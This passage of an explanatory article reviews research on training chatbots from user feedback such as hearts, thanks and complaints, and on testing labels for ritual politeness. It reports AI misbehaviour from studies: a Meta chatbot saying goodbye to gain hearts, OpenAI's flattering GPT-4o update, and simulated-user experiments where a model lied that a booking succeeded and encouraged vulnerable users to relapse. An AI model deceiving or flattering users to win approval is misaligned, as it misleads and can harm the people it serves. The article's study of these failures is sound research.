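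To apply the rubric cheaply, Sun and colleagues score each chat from a language model's internal activity rather than having the model write out a judgment. They give the model the chat and the rubric twice, once followed by the score 1 and once by the score 5, and record its activity each time. A simple statistical formula, fitted to 700 chats that human experts had scored by the same rubric, converts the difference between the two recordings into a score. With a small model, this costs about $4 per 100,000 chats, so Alibaba can afford to score all of its traffic.

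Sun and colleagues found high agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts agreed with each other at above 0.90. The formula agreed with the experts at 0.80, compared with 0.73 for a much more expensive language model that wrote out its scores.

As with the WildChat labels, high agreement shows only that people and a program can apply the rubric consistently. To test whether the rubric is right, someone would have to compare the scores with users' own ratings or with a check of whether the answers were correct. Sun and colleagues report neither comparison for these chats.

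The technique was also tested on a public collection of answers that people had rated for particular qualities, with a new formula fitted for each quality. Agreement was 0.70 for wordiness but only 0.50 for correctness. So even when the labels rate correctness directly, the method recovers them less well than it recovers labels for wordiness.

Sun and colleagues designed BoRP to measure satisfaction, and they say it doesn't replace the reward models used in training. Alibaba uses it to monitor the assistant and to compare versions in live tests. But if a company keeps whichever version scores higher, the rubric still affects which answers users get. A version that prompts warmer goodbyes could win the comparison without giving better answers.

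### What the reward model learns from a label

A reward model learns which features of a conversation and an answer predict the label, but its training data doesn't include the user's reason for giving that label. Suppose users tend to click a heart as they leave. Messages at the end of chats will then get more hearts than others, so phrases common in those messages, such as "take care" and "have a great day", will be associated with hearts. A reward model that learns this association will predict the hearts in the log more accurately.

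The prediction becomes misleading once a policy can choose the words. In the log, the chatbot usually said goodbye after the user had decided to leave, but a policy in training can say goodbye before then. The log probably contains few farewells in the middle of a conversation, so the reward model has had little chance to learn that users don't welcome them.

A reward model that counts thanks as approval can still perform well, however. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained two reward models on users' follow-up messages in WildChat, with "explicit satisfaction" as the highest of four levels. The larger model scored 69.7 per cent on a difficult test of picking the factually better answer despite distractions of style and length. The best of the eight conventional reward models in the comparison scored 62.8 per cent.

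One reason may be that thanks contributed so little. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, a language model classified only 1 per cent as positive and 17 per cent as negative. Peng and colleagues discarded most of the unclear ones. To get more positive examples, they also counted relevant follow-up questions as mild approval. Judging by these proportions, such questions probably far outnumbered the thanks, so the reward model learned mainly from complaints and continued interest. It could still prefer farewells, because their tests didn't check for that.

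In the same study, users sometimes complained when a model had rightly refused a dangerous request, and the labelling program marked those refusals as bad answers. Peng and colleagues found and corrected about 572 such labels among 186,000, or 0.3 per cent. This raised the share of test cases in which their smaller reward model chose the proper refusal from 28.5 to 90.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy on harmless requests from 97 to 72 per cent. Labels based on ritual politeness might do similar damage even if they are rare, because they too are concentrated in one kind of message.

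### Hearts as a reward

In a study at Meta, Han and colleagues followed the mistake through all three stages, with real users in the first and last. They used the heart reactions that people can give to the Meta AI chatbot's messages. Users gave hearts to about 0.1 per cent of the messages, most often when bonding with the chatbot, asking for recommendations or working on personal writing. They also often used a heart to end a chat warmly.

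Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it clearly expresses a good feeling, but it doesn't show what the feeling is about. A user who has received useful advice, said thanks and read the chatbot's goodbye may press the heart on the goodbye because it is the last message on the screen.

The reward model learned from a million conversations, 100,000 of which had a heart. Each example contained up to ten turns of history, the user's latest message, the chatbot's response and a label of 1 for a heart or 0 for none. A good answer without a heart therefore had the same label as a terrible one. The reward model learned to estimate the probability of a heart. Given one response with a heart and one without, it scored the one with the heart higher about 85 per cent of the time.

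Han and colleagues read the messages with hearts and found that they typically had an encouraging tone, seemed to end the conversation on a positive note, or gave a factual answer that users took to be correct. The reward model learned the first two patterns much better than the third. The responses it scored highest were often emotional and empathetic, and many were farewells, but it was poor at telling factual answers from false ones. Han and colleagues concluded that it would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

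They had also worried about which part of a conversation a label refers to. To test this, they took a public collection of paired answers, kept one answer from each pair, and labelled it 1 if annotators had preferred it and 0 if they hadn't. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3 per cent less accurate at ranking answers than one trained on pairs. But the annotators in that collection had always judged the last answer, so the test doesn't cover cases such as a user putting a heart on a goodbye in return for help five turns earlier.

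### Training on hearts and testing the result

Han and colleagues then trained three versions of a large Llama 3 model. All three gave a helpfulness reward model a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward model a weight of 0.3. The weight on hearts was zero in the baseline version, 0.1 in the moderate one and 0.3 in the aggressive one. For each prompt, the policy generated four responses, and training reinforced the one that scored best.

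Choosing the best of four responses can quickly make a rare habit common. Suppose one response in a hundred contains a farewell, and the reward model always scores it highest. The chance that at least one of four responses contains a farewell is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9 per cent, so 3.9 per cent of the chosen responses would contain one. If the policy then wrote farewells at that rate, the next round would raise their share to nearly 15 per cent. Several parts of Meta's training limited this process, including the helpfulness and safety scores and a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

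In a live test, Meta assigned users at random to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts for each:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in heart rate | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses in a safety test | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

The baseline received about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, so these increases amount to roughly 97 and 280 extra hearts per million. Han and colleagues put the 95 per cent range at about 1 to 19 per cent for the moderate version and 19 to 37 per cent for the aggressive one. Their calculation treats every prompt as independent, although one person may have sent many, so the true ranges are probably wider, and the moderate version's increase could easily be close to zero.

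Han and colleagues describe the loss of helpfulness as 4 and 16 per cent, but these percentages mean little because the score has no natural zero. They trained the helpfulness reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores into a predicted preference rate. The baseline and aggressive averages differ by 0.25. For two responses that far apart, the formula predicts that annotators will prefer the baseline's response about 56 per cent of the time. The loss is therefore real but modest, and it was measured by a reward model rather than by people who read the answers.

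Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions, such as "How can I help you further?" BlenderBot, by contrast, asked more questions when Pang and colleagues rewarded it for getting a reply. Each chatbot moved towards the point in a conversation where its reward was most common.

The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye to people who hadn't finished. In one chat, the user typed gibberish several times, and each time the chatbot replied with some version of "Bye! Take care, and I'll be here if you need anything". It also said goodbye to a user who had typed "ok". Between people, an "ok" at that point is at most a possible pre-closing, after which the other person can still continue the conversation.

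Han and colleagues say they saw this behaviour only in the aggressive version, but one of their examples from the moderate version looks much the same. When a user greeted the chatbot, it replied, "Hello! It was nice chatting with you", and wished them a wonderful day. A farewell makes no sense as a reply to a greeting, but the reward model scored it higher than the baseline's response, which asked how the user was and whether they wanted help.

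### How much the extra goodbyes explain

Han and colleagues report that messages containing "bye" in their training data were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Readers can use this figure to check whether the chatbot earned its extra hearts by saying goodbye.

Take a million messages from the baseline version, with 1,000 hearts. About 7,200 of these messages contain "bye". At twice the average rate, they get 14.4 hearts, which leaves 985.6 for the other 992,800 messages, or about 0.993 per thousand. If both rates stay the same while "bye" becomes more common, the totals are:

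| | Messages with "bye" | Their hearts | Hearts on other messages | Expected total | Observed total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7,200 | 14 | 986 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Moderate | 20,000 | 40 | 973 | 1,013 | 1,097 |
| Aggressive | 28,000 | 56 | 965 | 1,021 | 1,280 |

The extra goodbyes would therefore account for about 2 points of the 28 per cent rise in hearts in the aggressive version, and about 1.3 points of the 9.7 per cent rise in the moderate version. To explain the whole 28 per cent, a message with "bye" would have to be about fourteen times as likely as the average message to get a heart.

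The ratio of two might not have held in the live test. It comes from conversations in which the user was usually leaving anyway, and it is probably too high for farewells sent in reply to a greeting, because a user who gets one has little reason to send a heart.

But counting "bye" misses many farewells. The reply to the greeting didn't contain the word, and neither do "take care" or "have a wonderful day". If such phrases also became more common, farewells as a whole could explain more of the rise than this calculation suggests.

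Shorter conversations could also have raised the rate, because Han and colleagues measured hearts per prompt. Suppose a user gives one heart at the end of a ten-message chat, and a new version of the chatbot ends the same chat after eight messages. The rate rises by 25 per cent, from one in ten to one in eight, although the user still gives only one heart. A chatbot that asks half as many questions and says goodbye more often might well have shorter conversations, but Han and colleagues don't report conversation lengths, so the size of this effect is unknown.

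### What the warmer tone explains

Most of the rise probably came from a change in tone. The responses were about as long as before, but they were more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and a sentiment classifier rated them as more positive. The baseline replied "No worries, take care!" to a grateful user, while the moderate version wished the user a blessed day filled with joy, love and positivity.

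Some of these hearts may reflect a real improvement. The heart rate rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual chat, where people come partly for warmth. For a user who wants company, a kinder reply is a better answer. Han and colleagues hypothesize that the change of tone contributed to users' greater engagement.

But users may also respond to a warm message with a heart out of politeness, much as they may thank an assistant for saying goodbye. Pressing the heart takes less effort than typing "you too". If users give hearts for this reason, the warmer chatbot gets more of them because it more often writes messages that prompt a polite reply. This is only an inference, and the study doesn't distinguish hearts given out of politeness from those given for comfort or good advice.

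Whichever it was, the extra hearts aren't evidence of more accurate answers, since the reward model could barely distinguish true answers from false ones. For the same reason, the results from companionship don't apply to a question about cake tins. A cheerful answer with the wrong quantities might get more hearts than a plain one with the right quantities if users react before baking.

### The case for hearts

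Han and colleagues had checked the signal before they trained on it. Among new users, a rise of ten percentage points in the share of first-day messages given a heart was associated with 8 per cent higher odds of being active in the second week. The same rise was associated with 5 per cent higher odds for thumbs-up and 7 per cent lower odds for thumbs-down. They adjusted for several factors, including how many prompts people sent on the first day.

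This is a sensible check, because people seldom keep using a product that disappoints them, but the difference is small. If a user who gives no hearts has a 50 per cent chance of staying, a similar user who gives a heart to one message in ten would have about a 52 per cent chance. The comparison is also between different people, and those who enjoy affectionate chats may both give hearts and come back. It therefore doesn't show that a chatbot that elicits more hearts will keep more users, and Han and colleagues don't report how many people stayed with each version in the live test.

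Their other main argument is that the reward model could predict online results. They took ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly to earn hearts, and had each answer the same 10,000 prompts. The reward model's average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts when Meta tested these versions. With only ten versions, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even 0.80 would be useful.

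The correlation shows only that the score predicts hearts. If users give hearts out of habit at the end of a chat, a reward model that has learned the habit will predict them very well. Han and colleagues recognise this limitation and recommend using the score to screen new versions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety, because on its own it would mainly favour a positive tone.

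The reward model's predictions also held up reasonably well after training. Its average score rose by 18 per cent for the moderate version and 33 per cent for the aggressive one, while hearts actually rose by 9.7 and 28 per cent. So the chatbot did get more hearts, unlike in many cases of reward hacking, where only the reward model's score improves. The problem was that hearts didn't reliably indicate good answers, and predicting hearts more accurately couldn't fix that.

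### When users really do approve

Training on approval can also go wrong when the approval isn't ritual. A user who gives a heart to a goodbye may have no opinion of any particular answer, but one who clicks "like" because the model called their business plan brilliant is judging what the model wrote. That judgment may still be poor, and a policy can learn to exploit it.

OpenAI's withdrawn GPT-4o update of April 2025 belongs mainly to this second kind. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. In its post-mortem, OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged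 impulsive decisions.

Before the launch, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. However, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery, so it had only the testers' impressions to weigh against these results, and it went with the results. It finished releasing the update on a Friday and began to withdraw it the following Monday.

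The evidence on the clicks themselves is limited. OpenAI's account was an early assessment, and the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and recent data. The company suggests that the problem came from combining several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Politeness could have played some part, but people don't need to click a thumb to end a chat, and OpenAI describes a model that pleased people by agreeing with them.

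In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) produced more extreme behaviour by repeatedly training a small Llama model on ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one setting, the user asked for help with a booking, but the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the model reported the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded.

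In another setting, Williams and colleagues simulated users who talked about temptations such as going back to heroin. Only 2 per cent of these users rewarded the model for encouraging them to give in, and their descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage those users while still giving the other 98 per cent appropriate advice. The trained models often did no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and abusive language, and a developer who looked only at average behaviour could easily miss the harm.

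The experiment used only simulated users, which the researchers designed to give ratings that a model could exploit. It therefore shows what this kind of training can produce, not how often it happens in practice. Williams and colleagues argue that the results matter as long as a small minority of real users would react in similar ways.

They also used another language model to identify harmful conversations and removed these from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the trained model from lying about success, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead. Separating ritual from evaluation wouldn't have prevented the original lie either. A traveller who writes "Thank you, that's exactly the flight I wanted" is evaluating a particular result, but doesn't yet know that they have no ticket.

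## Do corrections teach a model more than approval does?

Approval can mark an answer as worth imitating. A correction may be more useful for training because it can also show what should change. None of the experiments below tests this directly by training one model on praised answers and another on an equal number of corrected ones. The evidence comes from different models and tests, and in several cases a control reproduces most of the gain.

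### Imitating answers that users liked

Don-Yehiya and colleagues' 2024 study contains the main experiment in favour of approval. They took 8,448 answers from LMSYS that had drawn positive feedback and trained three small language models to imitate them. A person then did a blind comparison of 100 answers from each trained model with answers from the same model before this training. The smallest trained model won 69 per cent of its comparisons, the middle one 81.5 per cent and the largest 77 per cent.

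They were competing against weak opponents, however. The original models had learned to continue text but not to hold a conversation, so imitating almost any reasonable set of chats might have improved them. Don-Yehiya and colleagues checked this by training a second copy of the largest model on an equally large random selection of chats. Three automated judges, two of them reward models, compared each version with the original:

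| Answers used in training | First reward model | Second reward model | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Answers that drew positive feedback | 70% | 72% | 78% |
| The same, then objections as well | 74% | 75% | 79% |

Most of the improvement therefore came simply from training on chats. Choosing the answers by users' approval added three to six percentage points. No person judged the control, and the researchers don't report whether chance could explain a difference this small. The judges weren't always reliable either. One reward model gave the smallest trained model 31 per cent of the wins, while the human annotator gave it 69 per cent.

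If approval is weak evidence, the gain should be small. In the earlier example with invented rates, 80 per cent of all answers were good, compared with 83 per cent of the answers that users gave thanks for. A set of answers chosen because users gave thanks would therefore be only slightly better than a random set.

For the last row, Don-Yehiya and colleagues continued training with a method called KTO, which makes praised answers more likely and criticised ones less likely. This added another one to four points, though some of that gain may be due to the extra training. KTO uses only the fact that a user objected, not what the user said was wrong.

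### Using the content of a complaint

Liu and colleagues tested whether the content of complaints helps train a model. They collected requests whose answers had drawn complaints and had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer them again. In one version they gave it only the original request, and in the other they added the old answer and the complaint. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 new answers from one version or the other. GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets, so any difference in the results should come from the complaints.

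They tested the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 fairly short questions written for the purpose, and on 500 questions from WildBench, which come from real users and are about five times as long. GPT-4 scored the answers, on a different scale for each test:

| Model and source of chats | MT-Bench, without complaints | MT-Bench, with complaints | WildBench, without complaints | WildBench, with complaints |
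|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna, LMSYS | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| Mistral, LMSYS | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| Vicuna, WildChat | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| Mistral, WildChat | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

Using the complaints in training improved three of the four scores on the short questions but lowered all four on the harder ones. On WildBench, Vicuna even scored below the 26.0 it had before any of this training.

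One likely reason is that the small models learned to give the new answer in reply to the original request, which didn't include the complaint. A model that learns to answer a request for a pasta recipe with a vegan one, for instance, learns to guess at wishes the user hasn't expressed. Liu and colleagues suggest that this habit hurts performance on WildBench, where the requests are already detailed and a model does best by following them closely.

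Many of the complaints may also have been misclassified. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, human annotators agreed with only about 30 per cent of the program's negative labels. If the training data was similar, GPT-4o-mini was often incorporating an ordinary follow-up request into the answer to an earlier question.

Ignoring the content of the feedback was no safer. When Liu and colleagues used KTO on praised and criticised answers, Vicuna's scores hardly changed on the short questions and fell on the harder ones. Mistral's scores mostly improved, but they had started much lower.

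### Repairing known faults

Don-Yehiya and colleagues (2026) argue that such results understate the value of complaints. Real chats seldom record what was wrong with an answer, so the researchers also used the deliberately spoiled answers described earlier, with four kinds of fault for each of 500 difficult questions.

The same model wrote three complaints about each fault in the style of a hurried user. One explained how to fix the fault, one said only what was wrong, and one was as blunt as "Nope." Gemini 3 Flash and a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, then revised the faulty answers with or without a complaint. The table shows how often the revision removed the fault, according to a stronger model that knew how to fix it:

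| Model revising the answer | No complaint | Says only that it is wrong | Says what is wrong | Says how to fix it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger (Gemini 3 Flash) | 86.3% | 89.7% | 92.8% | 95.6% |
| Smaller (Qwen3-8B) | 49.2% | 59.5% | 65.9% | 80.8% |

The more the user explained, the more faults the model fixed. Even a bare "wrong" helped on average, perhaps because it prompted the model to keep looking. But every complaint in this experiment was true, whereas a user in a real chat may say "wrong" about a correct answer.

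The gains on real chats mentioned earlier, 19 percentage points for the larger model and 27 for the smaller, are less trustworthy. The automated check agreed well with human labels on the artificial faults (a kappa of 0.81) but only weakly on the real ones (0.24). In the real chats, it also measured only whether the revision did what the user had asked. That clearly favors a model that has read the request, and doing what a user asks doesn't always make an answer better.

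Don-Yehiya and colleagues didn't train a model in this study either. Their results cover complaints but not praise, and show that a complaint contains information a model can use to revise its current answer. They expect the benefit to carry over to training, but a trained model would have to apply the lesson to other people's requests.

### Judges that miss the repair

Don-Yehiya and colleagues think complaints looked unhelpful in earlier work because of the automated judges. To test this, they took the cases in which only the revision written with feedback had fixed the problem and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between the two revisions. In the real chats, it chose the repaired answer in 34 per cent of the larger model's 215 cases and 54 per cent of the smaller model's 274. With the artificial faults, the figures were 55 per cent for the larger model and 81 per cent for the smaller.

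One explanation is that a model has trouble recognising a repair it couldn't have made itself. When the larger model judged the smaller one's revisions, it chose correctly in 88 per cent of the cases where it could fix the fault unaided, but in only 72 per cent of those where it had needed the complaint. Style may also have misled the judge. Revisions written with a complaint more often improved the content, while those written without one more often improved the tone or layout.

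The low figures for real chats are harder to interpret. Only the automated check, which agreed weakly with people, classed these cases as decisive. The judge's instructions also didn't include the complaint, so the judge may have reasonably preferred an answer that would suit most other users. Don-Yehiya and colleagues couldn't settle this by hand because their annotators found the long answers too difficult to compare.

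Biased judging is also unlikely to explain all of Liu and colleagues' results. GPT-4 scored both of their tests, and on one it gave higher marks to models trained with complaints. Its bias would have to be far stronger on long requests to account for a fall from 52 to 32.

### Rereading an answer with hindsight

Buening and colleagues call their method, which needs no judge or reward model during training, self-distillation. It has four steps:

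1. The model answers a request. The developer records how probable the model considered each token, which is a word or part of a word.
2. The developer adds the user's next message to the original request, with an instruction to use this "future" message as guidance.
3. The model goes through the same answer again with the longer prompt. It writes nothing new and only recalculates the probability of each token.
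4. Training makes a token more likely if its probability rose and less likely if it fell. The model learns to do this when it sees only the original request.

The signal for each token is the logarithm of the change:

signal = ln [P(token | request, next message, earlier tokens) / P(token | request, earlier tokens)]

In one of Buening and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer to whether water is wet. The model says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains that they asked for only one word. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the complaint raises the probability of "YES" from 0.80 to 0.84 and lowers the probability of the comma after it from 0.50 to 0.05. The signals are then about +0.05 and −2.3, so training barely affects "YES" but strongly discourages the model from continuing after it. KTO would treat the whole answer as bad.

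Buening and colleagues trained models on about 50,000 exchanges from the part of WildChat that Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback. Qwen3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 49.3 to 51.9 per cent, and the model improved slightly on all four other tests. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 per cent on AlpacaEval but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on difficult mathematics and coding. When trained on randomly chosen WildChat conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained less and got slightly worse at the difficult tasks.

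As a control, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the answers in the log, and its AlpacaEval win rate fell by half, to 18.9 per cent. Older OpenAI models had written those answers, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations, so the control doesn't test praised answers on their own. It still suggests that learning from approval has a limit, because a model that already writes better answers than older models has little to gain from copying even the answers users liked most.

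### What a bare "thanks" would do to the signal

The words "great, thanks, bye" give no guidance on how to adapt a cake recipe. If the model reads them that way, the probabilities it assigns to its answer should hardly change on rereading, so it should learn almost nothing from the farewell. That would be an advantage over a reward model that has learned to treat thanks as approval.

Buening and colleagues didn't test a bare "thanks" separately. Their closest test used unrelated messages, such as a request for 27 times 4 after the model had written an email. The signal was close to zero, but sometimes weakly positive, especially for tokens the model had predicted with low confidence. They suggest that the model often treats a change of topic as neutral or mildly favourable evidence about its last answer.

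The messages reported to produce strong signals also include positive reactions. A "thanks" could therefore act like the multiplication question or like praise, and with only 24 examples, it is hard to guess which. If it acts like praise, training would reinforce the whole recipe, including a wrong baking time that the user hadn't noticed. Even weak reinforcement could add up if it followed every polite goodbye.

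The mathematics doesn't settle the question. Buening and colleagues prove that the method increases the user's satisfaction under assumptions they call idealised. One is that the model follows Bayes' rule when it rereads an answer:

P(answer | request, message) / P(answer | request) = P(message | request, answer) / P(message | request)

If users say thanks equally often after every answer, the right-hand side is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the model learns nothing from the thanks. But users complain more often after bad answers, so by the same rule a complaint should make a bad answer more probable, which is the opposite of the intended effect. The method probably works in practice because the prompt presents the user's message as guidance, and a complaint contains some information about how to improve the answer.

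Vague complaints may not contain enough information for a model to learn from. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) examines similar training with feedback from the task environment instead of users. This feedback often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure. The paper's proposed remedy is to have the model work out the cause before it learns from the feedback.

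### Corrections as personal preferences

Jin and colleagues deal with the vegan pasta problem by linking each correction to the person who made it. Their model rewrites its unsatisfactory answer using the user's follow-up message, then learns to prefer the rewrite to the original. During training, it also receives a summary of the user's preferences from their other chats, so it can learn that the vegan recipe is better for this user, but not necessarily for everyone.

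They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, with a language model judging how each user would have rated the answers. Before training, Llama's answers beat the original ChatGPT answers 32.5 per cent of the time. Training on rewrites made without the user's follow-up message raised this to 46.3 per cent, and training on rewrites guided by the message raised it to 52.0 per cent. The follow-up messages therefore account for about 6 of the 20 points gained. Ten human participants preferred the model trained with the messages to the untrained one 72.6 per cent of the time, but they didn't compare it with the model trained without the messages.

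The method also relies heavily on filtering. Jin and colleagues discarded rewrites that a reward model scored below the original, along with other low-quality data. Without the filters, the gain on users' requests shrank from 23.4 points to 2.5. But if Don-Yehiya and colleagues are right about automated judges, the reward-model filter discards some real repairs along with the bad advice.

A correction doesn't need to include the solution. Jin and colleagues took 10,000 faulty solutions to mathematics problems and simulated users who said only which step seemed wrong. After training on the rewritten solutions, the model's average score on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. The simulated users were unusually reliable because human annotators had already marked the mistakes. Jin and colleagues did not report a version of this test without the comments, so it is unclear how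 much the comments contributed.

Corrections can teach a model to leave out pleasantries. Buening and colleagues trained a model on three simulated preferences in turn, including a dislike of filler such as "Good question" and "I hope this helps!" The model kept the earlier preferences as it learned the later ones. By contrast, Meta's training on hearts made its chatbot's replies more cheerful and its goodbyes more frequent.

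*UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) adapts a model to one user without training it. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. For each of a user's past chats, the method subtracts the list for the model's first answer from the list for an answer it gave after the user requested changes. It averages these differences and adds the result to the model's internal numbers when the same user asks something new. If the user often asks for shorter answers, the average should point towards brevity, while changes that concerned only one task should partly cancel out.

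In a test with 40 simulated users and an automated judge, the best version raised the smaller model's Elo rating from 1364 to 1605 and the larger model's from 1342 to 1592. With gaps of this size, the improved model would win about four in five comparisons with the original. But much of the improvement wasn't specific to the user. When Wang and colleagues tried other people's adjustments on five of the users, each user's own adjustment scored only 32 to 105 points higher. Revised answers may have features that most users like, or that this judge rates highly.

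Ritual turns could distort such an average. The best version compares the first answer in each chat with the last one. If a real user ends the chat with "thanks", the last answer will probably be some form of "You're welcome", and the adjustment will point partly towards pleasantries. A developer would have to remove these endings first.

### When corrections mislead

Some users try to correct answers that were already right. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) cites earlier findings that models frequently abandon a correct answer when a user challenges it. But it also reports that a challenge containing no information, such as "Are you sure?", can lead a model to correct a real mistake if the model has room to reason before answering.

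*Recalling Too Well* (2026) describes a similar problem in systems that remember what users have told them. When the stored information was right, models that had first answered wrongly switched to the correct answer in 72 to 87 per cent of cases on a moral test and 38 to 43 per cent on a science test. But the same mechanism also leads them to adopt users' false beliefs. The effect fell sharply when the user had accepted the assistant's objection and admitted the mistake. A developer should therefore check whether the user later withdrew a correction.

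Removing the false corrections may not be enough. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on examples in which the user gives the greatest common divisor of two numbers, always correctly, and the model confirms it. These models later confirm wrong answers too. The user was never wrong in the training data, so the models learned to agree with the user. Corrections that are all true could teach the same habit.

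Other corrections are sincere but harmful, like the complaints about proper refusals that Peng and colleagues had to relabel. Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't by itself tell well-meant feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behaviour. Wang and colleagues warn that some users prefer flattery or unjustified confidence. A method that adapts to each person would give those users more of both.

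Training on complaints alone also leaves out what went well. The user who objected to the factor of 1.25 didn't mention that the list of ingredients was clear, so a model trained only on the objection gets no signal to keep the list. Jin and colleagues found that training on pairs of better and worse answers worked better than training on the better ones alone, because the model also learned what to avoid. But each worse answer came with a better one for comparison. Specific praise, such as "I'd never have thought of the tin's area", could show which parts of an answer to keep. None of these experiments separated such remarks from a bare "thanks" in training.

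## How can a training pipeline test for ritual and discount it?

A developer can measure how much a bare "thanks" affects the labels before training on them. The simplest test changes only the farewell in a chat.

### Adding and removing "thanks, bye"

The developer takes a sample of finished chats and makes two copies of each, one that ends with "thanks, bye" and one without it. The satisfaction-labeling program scores both copies, and the average difference is the effect of the farewell. In the cake chat, the farewell supplied 13 of the 22 points in the invented rubric score, 7 for the thanks and 6 for "great". Without it, the score would be 9.

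The difference doesn't have to be zero, since thanks may be weak evidence of a good answer. It should match the likelihood ratio that the developer has measured on independently judged answers. Suppose the program reports the probability that an answer was good, and the farewell raises it from 80 to 95 per cent. The odds go from 4 to 19, which would be right only if users were almost five times as likely to say thanks after a good answer as after a bad one. If the measured ratio is 1.2, the score should rise only to 83 per cent.

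The developer then plants an error in the answer, such as a baking time that is far too short, and puts the same farewell after it. With invented scores out of 100, the four versions might come out like this:

| | No farewell | "Thanks, bye" |
|---|---|---|
| Right baking time | 70 | 85 |
| Wrong baking time | 40 | 80 |

The program takes off 30 points for the error when the user doesn't say goodbye, but only 5 when the user does, so the user's politeness cancels most of the penalty. That may be acceptable in a measure of satisfaction, but not in a score used to choose which answers a model should imitate.

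Two other endings help interpret the result. Adding "I'm closing the window now" tests whether any ending raises the score. Adding "thanks, it baked right through" should raise the score more than a bare "thanks" does.

A reward model needs a different version of the test, because it scores an answer before the user has replied. In this version, the developer adds "Take care, and have a wonderful day!" to the answer itself. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* describes how reward models come to rely on superficial features such as length and formatting, and proposes a training method, CROME, to make them depend on qualities such as factual accuracy instead. Farewells aren't among its examples, but they could mislead a reward model in the same way.

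Scoring the copies takes little effort. Most of the work is having people check that the planted errors are real and that the edited chats still make sense. The test can't show how informative users' thanks are, so the developer also needs the measured ratio.

### Counterfactual dialogues

No published study appears to have run this test on thanks alone, but some satisfaction estimators are obvious candidates for it. For example, *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) lists "The user thanks the assistant" among the signs it uses to estimate satisfaction in the MultiWOZ booking dialogues.

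The nearest published test changes the system's answer instead. Abolghasemi (2026), in *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems*, had GPT-4 rewrite the last answer in dialogues from MultiWOZ and a similar collection so that a satisfied user would become dissatisfied, or the reverse. In one example, the original answer is that a guesthouse welcomes children, and the rewritten answer is that the system doesn't know. Human annotators confirmed that the rewrite reversed the user's likely satisfaction in 64 per cent of the MultiWOZ cases and 80 per cent of the others, and Abolghasemi kept only those cases.

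One widely used estimator, a small language model trained on labelled dialogues, correctly classified 95.3 per cent of the original MultiWOZ dialogues and 3.5 per cent of the rewritten ones. It would get exactly the same scores by labelling every dialogue "satisfied", since 811 of the 851 original dialogues had that label but only 19 of the 543 rewritten ones did. Zephyr, a general language model given only a few examples, scored 74 per cent on the originals and 89 per cent on the rewritten dialogues.

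This experiment shows that an estimator can score very well on ordinary data while ignoring the answer. It doesn't show how estimators would treat a polite reply to the rewritten answer, because they judged satisfaction before the user's next message. A developer could test this by adding the same "thanks, bye" to both versions of each dialogue.

### A correction for missing reactions

Some methods try to correct the labels instead of testing them. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback*, Wang and colleagues try to stop a reward model from treating every answer that gets no reaction as a bad one.

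Their method, ImplicitRM, builds on the idea that a reaction requires both a hidden preference for the answer and an inclination to react. The log records neither directly. In the invented figures below, users like 80 of every 100 answers. They are inclined to react to 60 per cent of answers to factual questions, but to only 5 per cent of answers in open conversation:

| User | What the log shows | Factual questions | Open conversation |
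|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the answer, inclined to react | A reaction | 48 | 4 |
| Likes the answer, not inclined to react | Nothing | 32 | 76 |
| Dislikes the answer, inclined to react | Nothing | 12 | 1 |
| Dislikes the answer, not inclined to react | Nothing | 8 | 19 |

Users left 52 answers to factual questions without a reaction, and they liked 32 of these, or 62 per cent. In open conversation they liked 76 of the 96, or 79 per cent. In general, if p is the chance that the user likes an answer and t the chance that they are inclined to react, then:

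P(liked | no reaction) = p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

The method uses this formula in four steps:

1. Two small networks read the request and the answer. One estimates p and the other estimates t.
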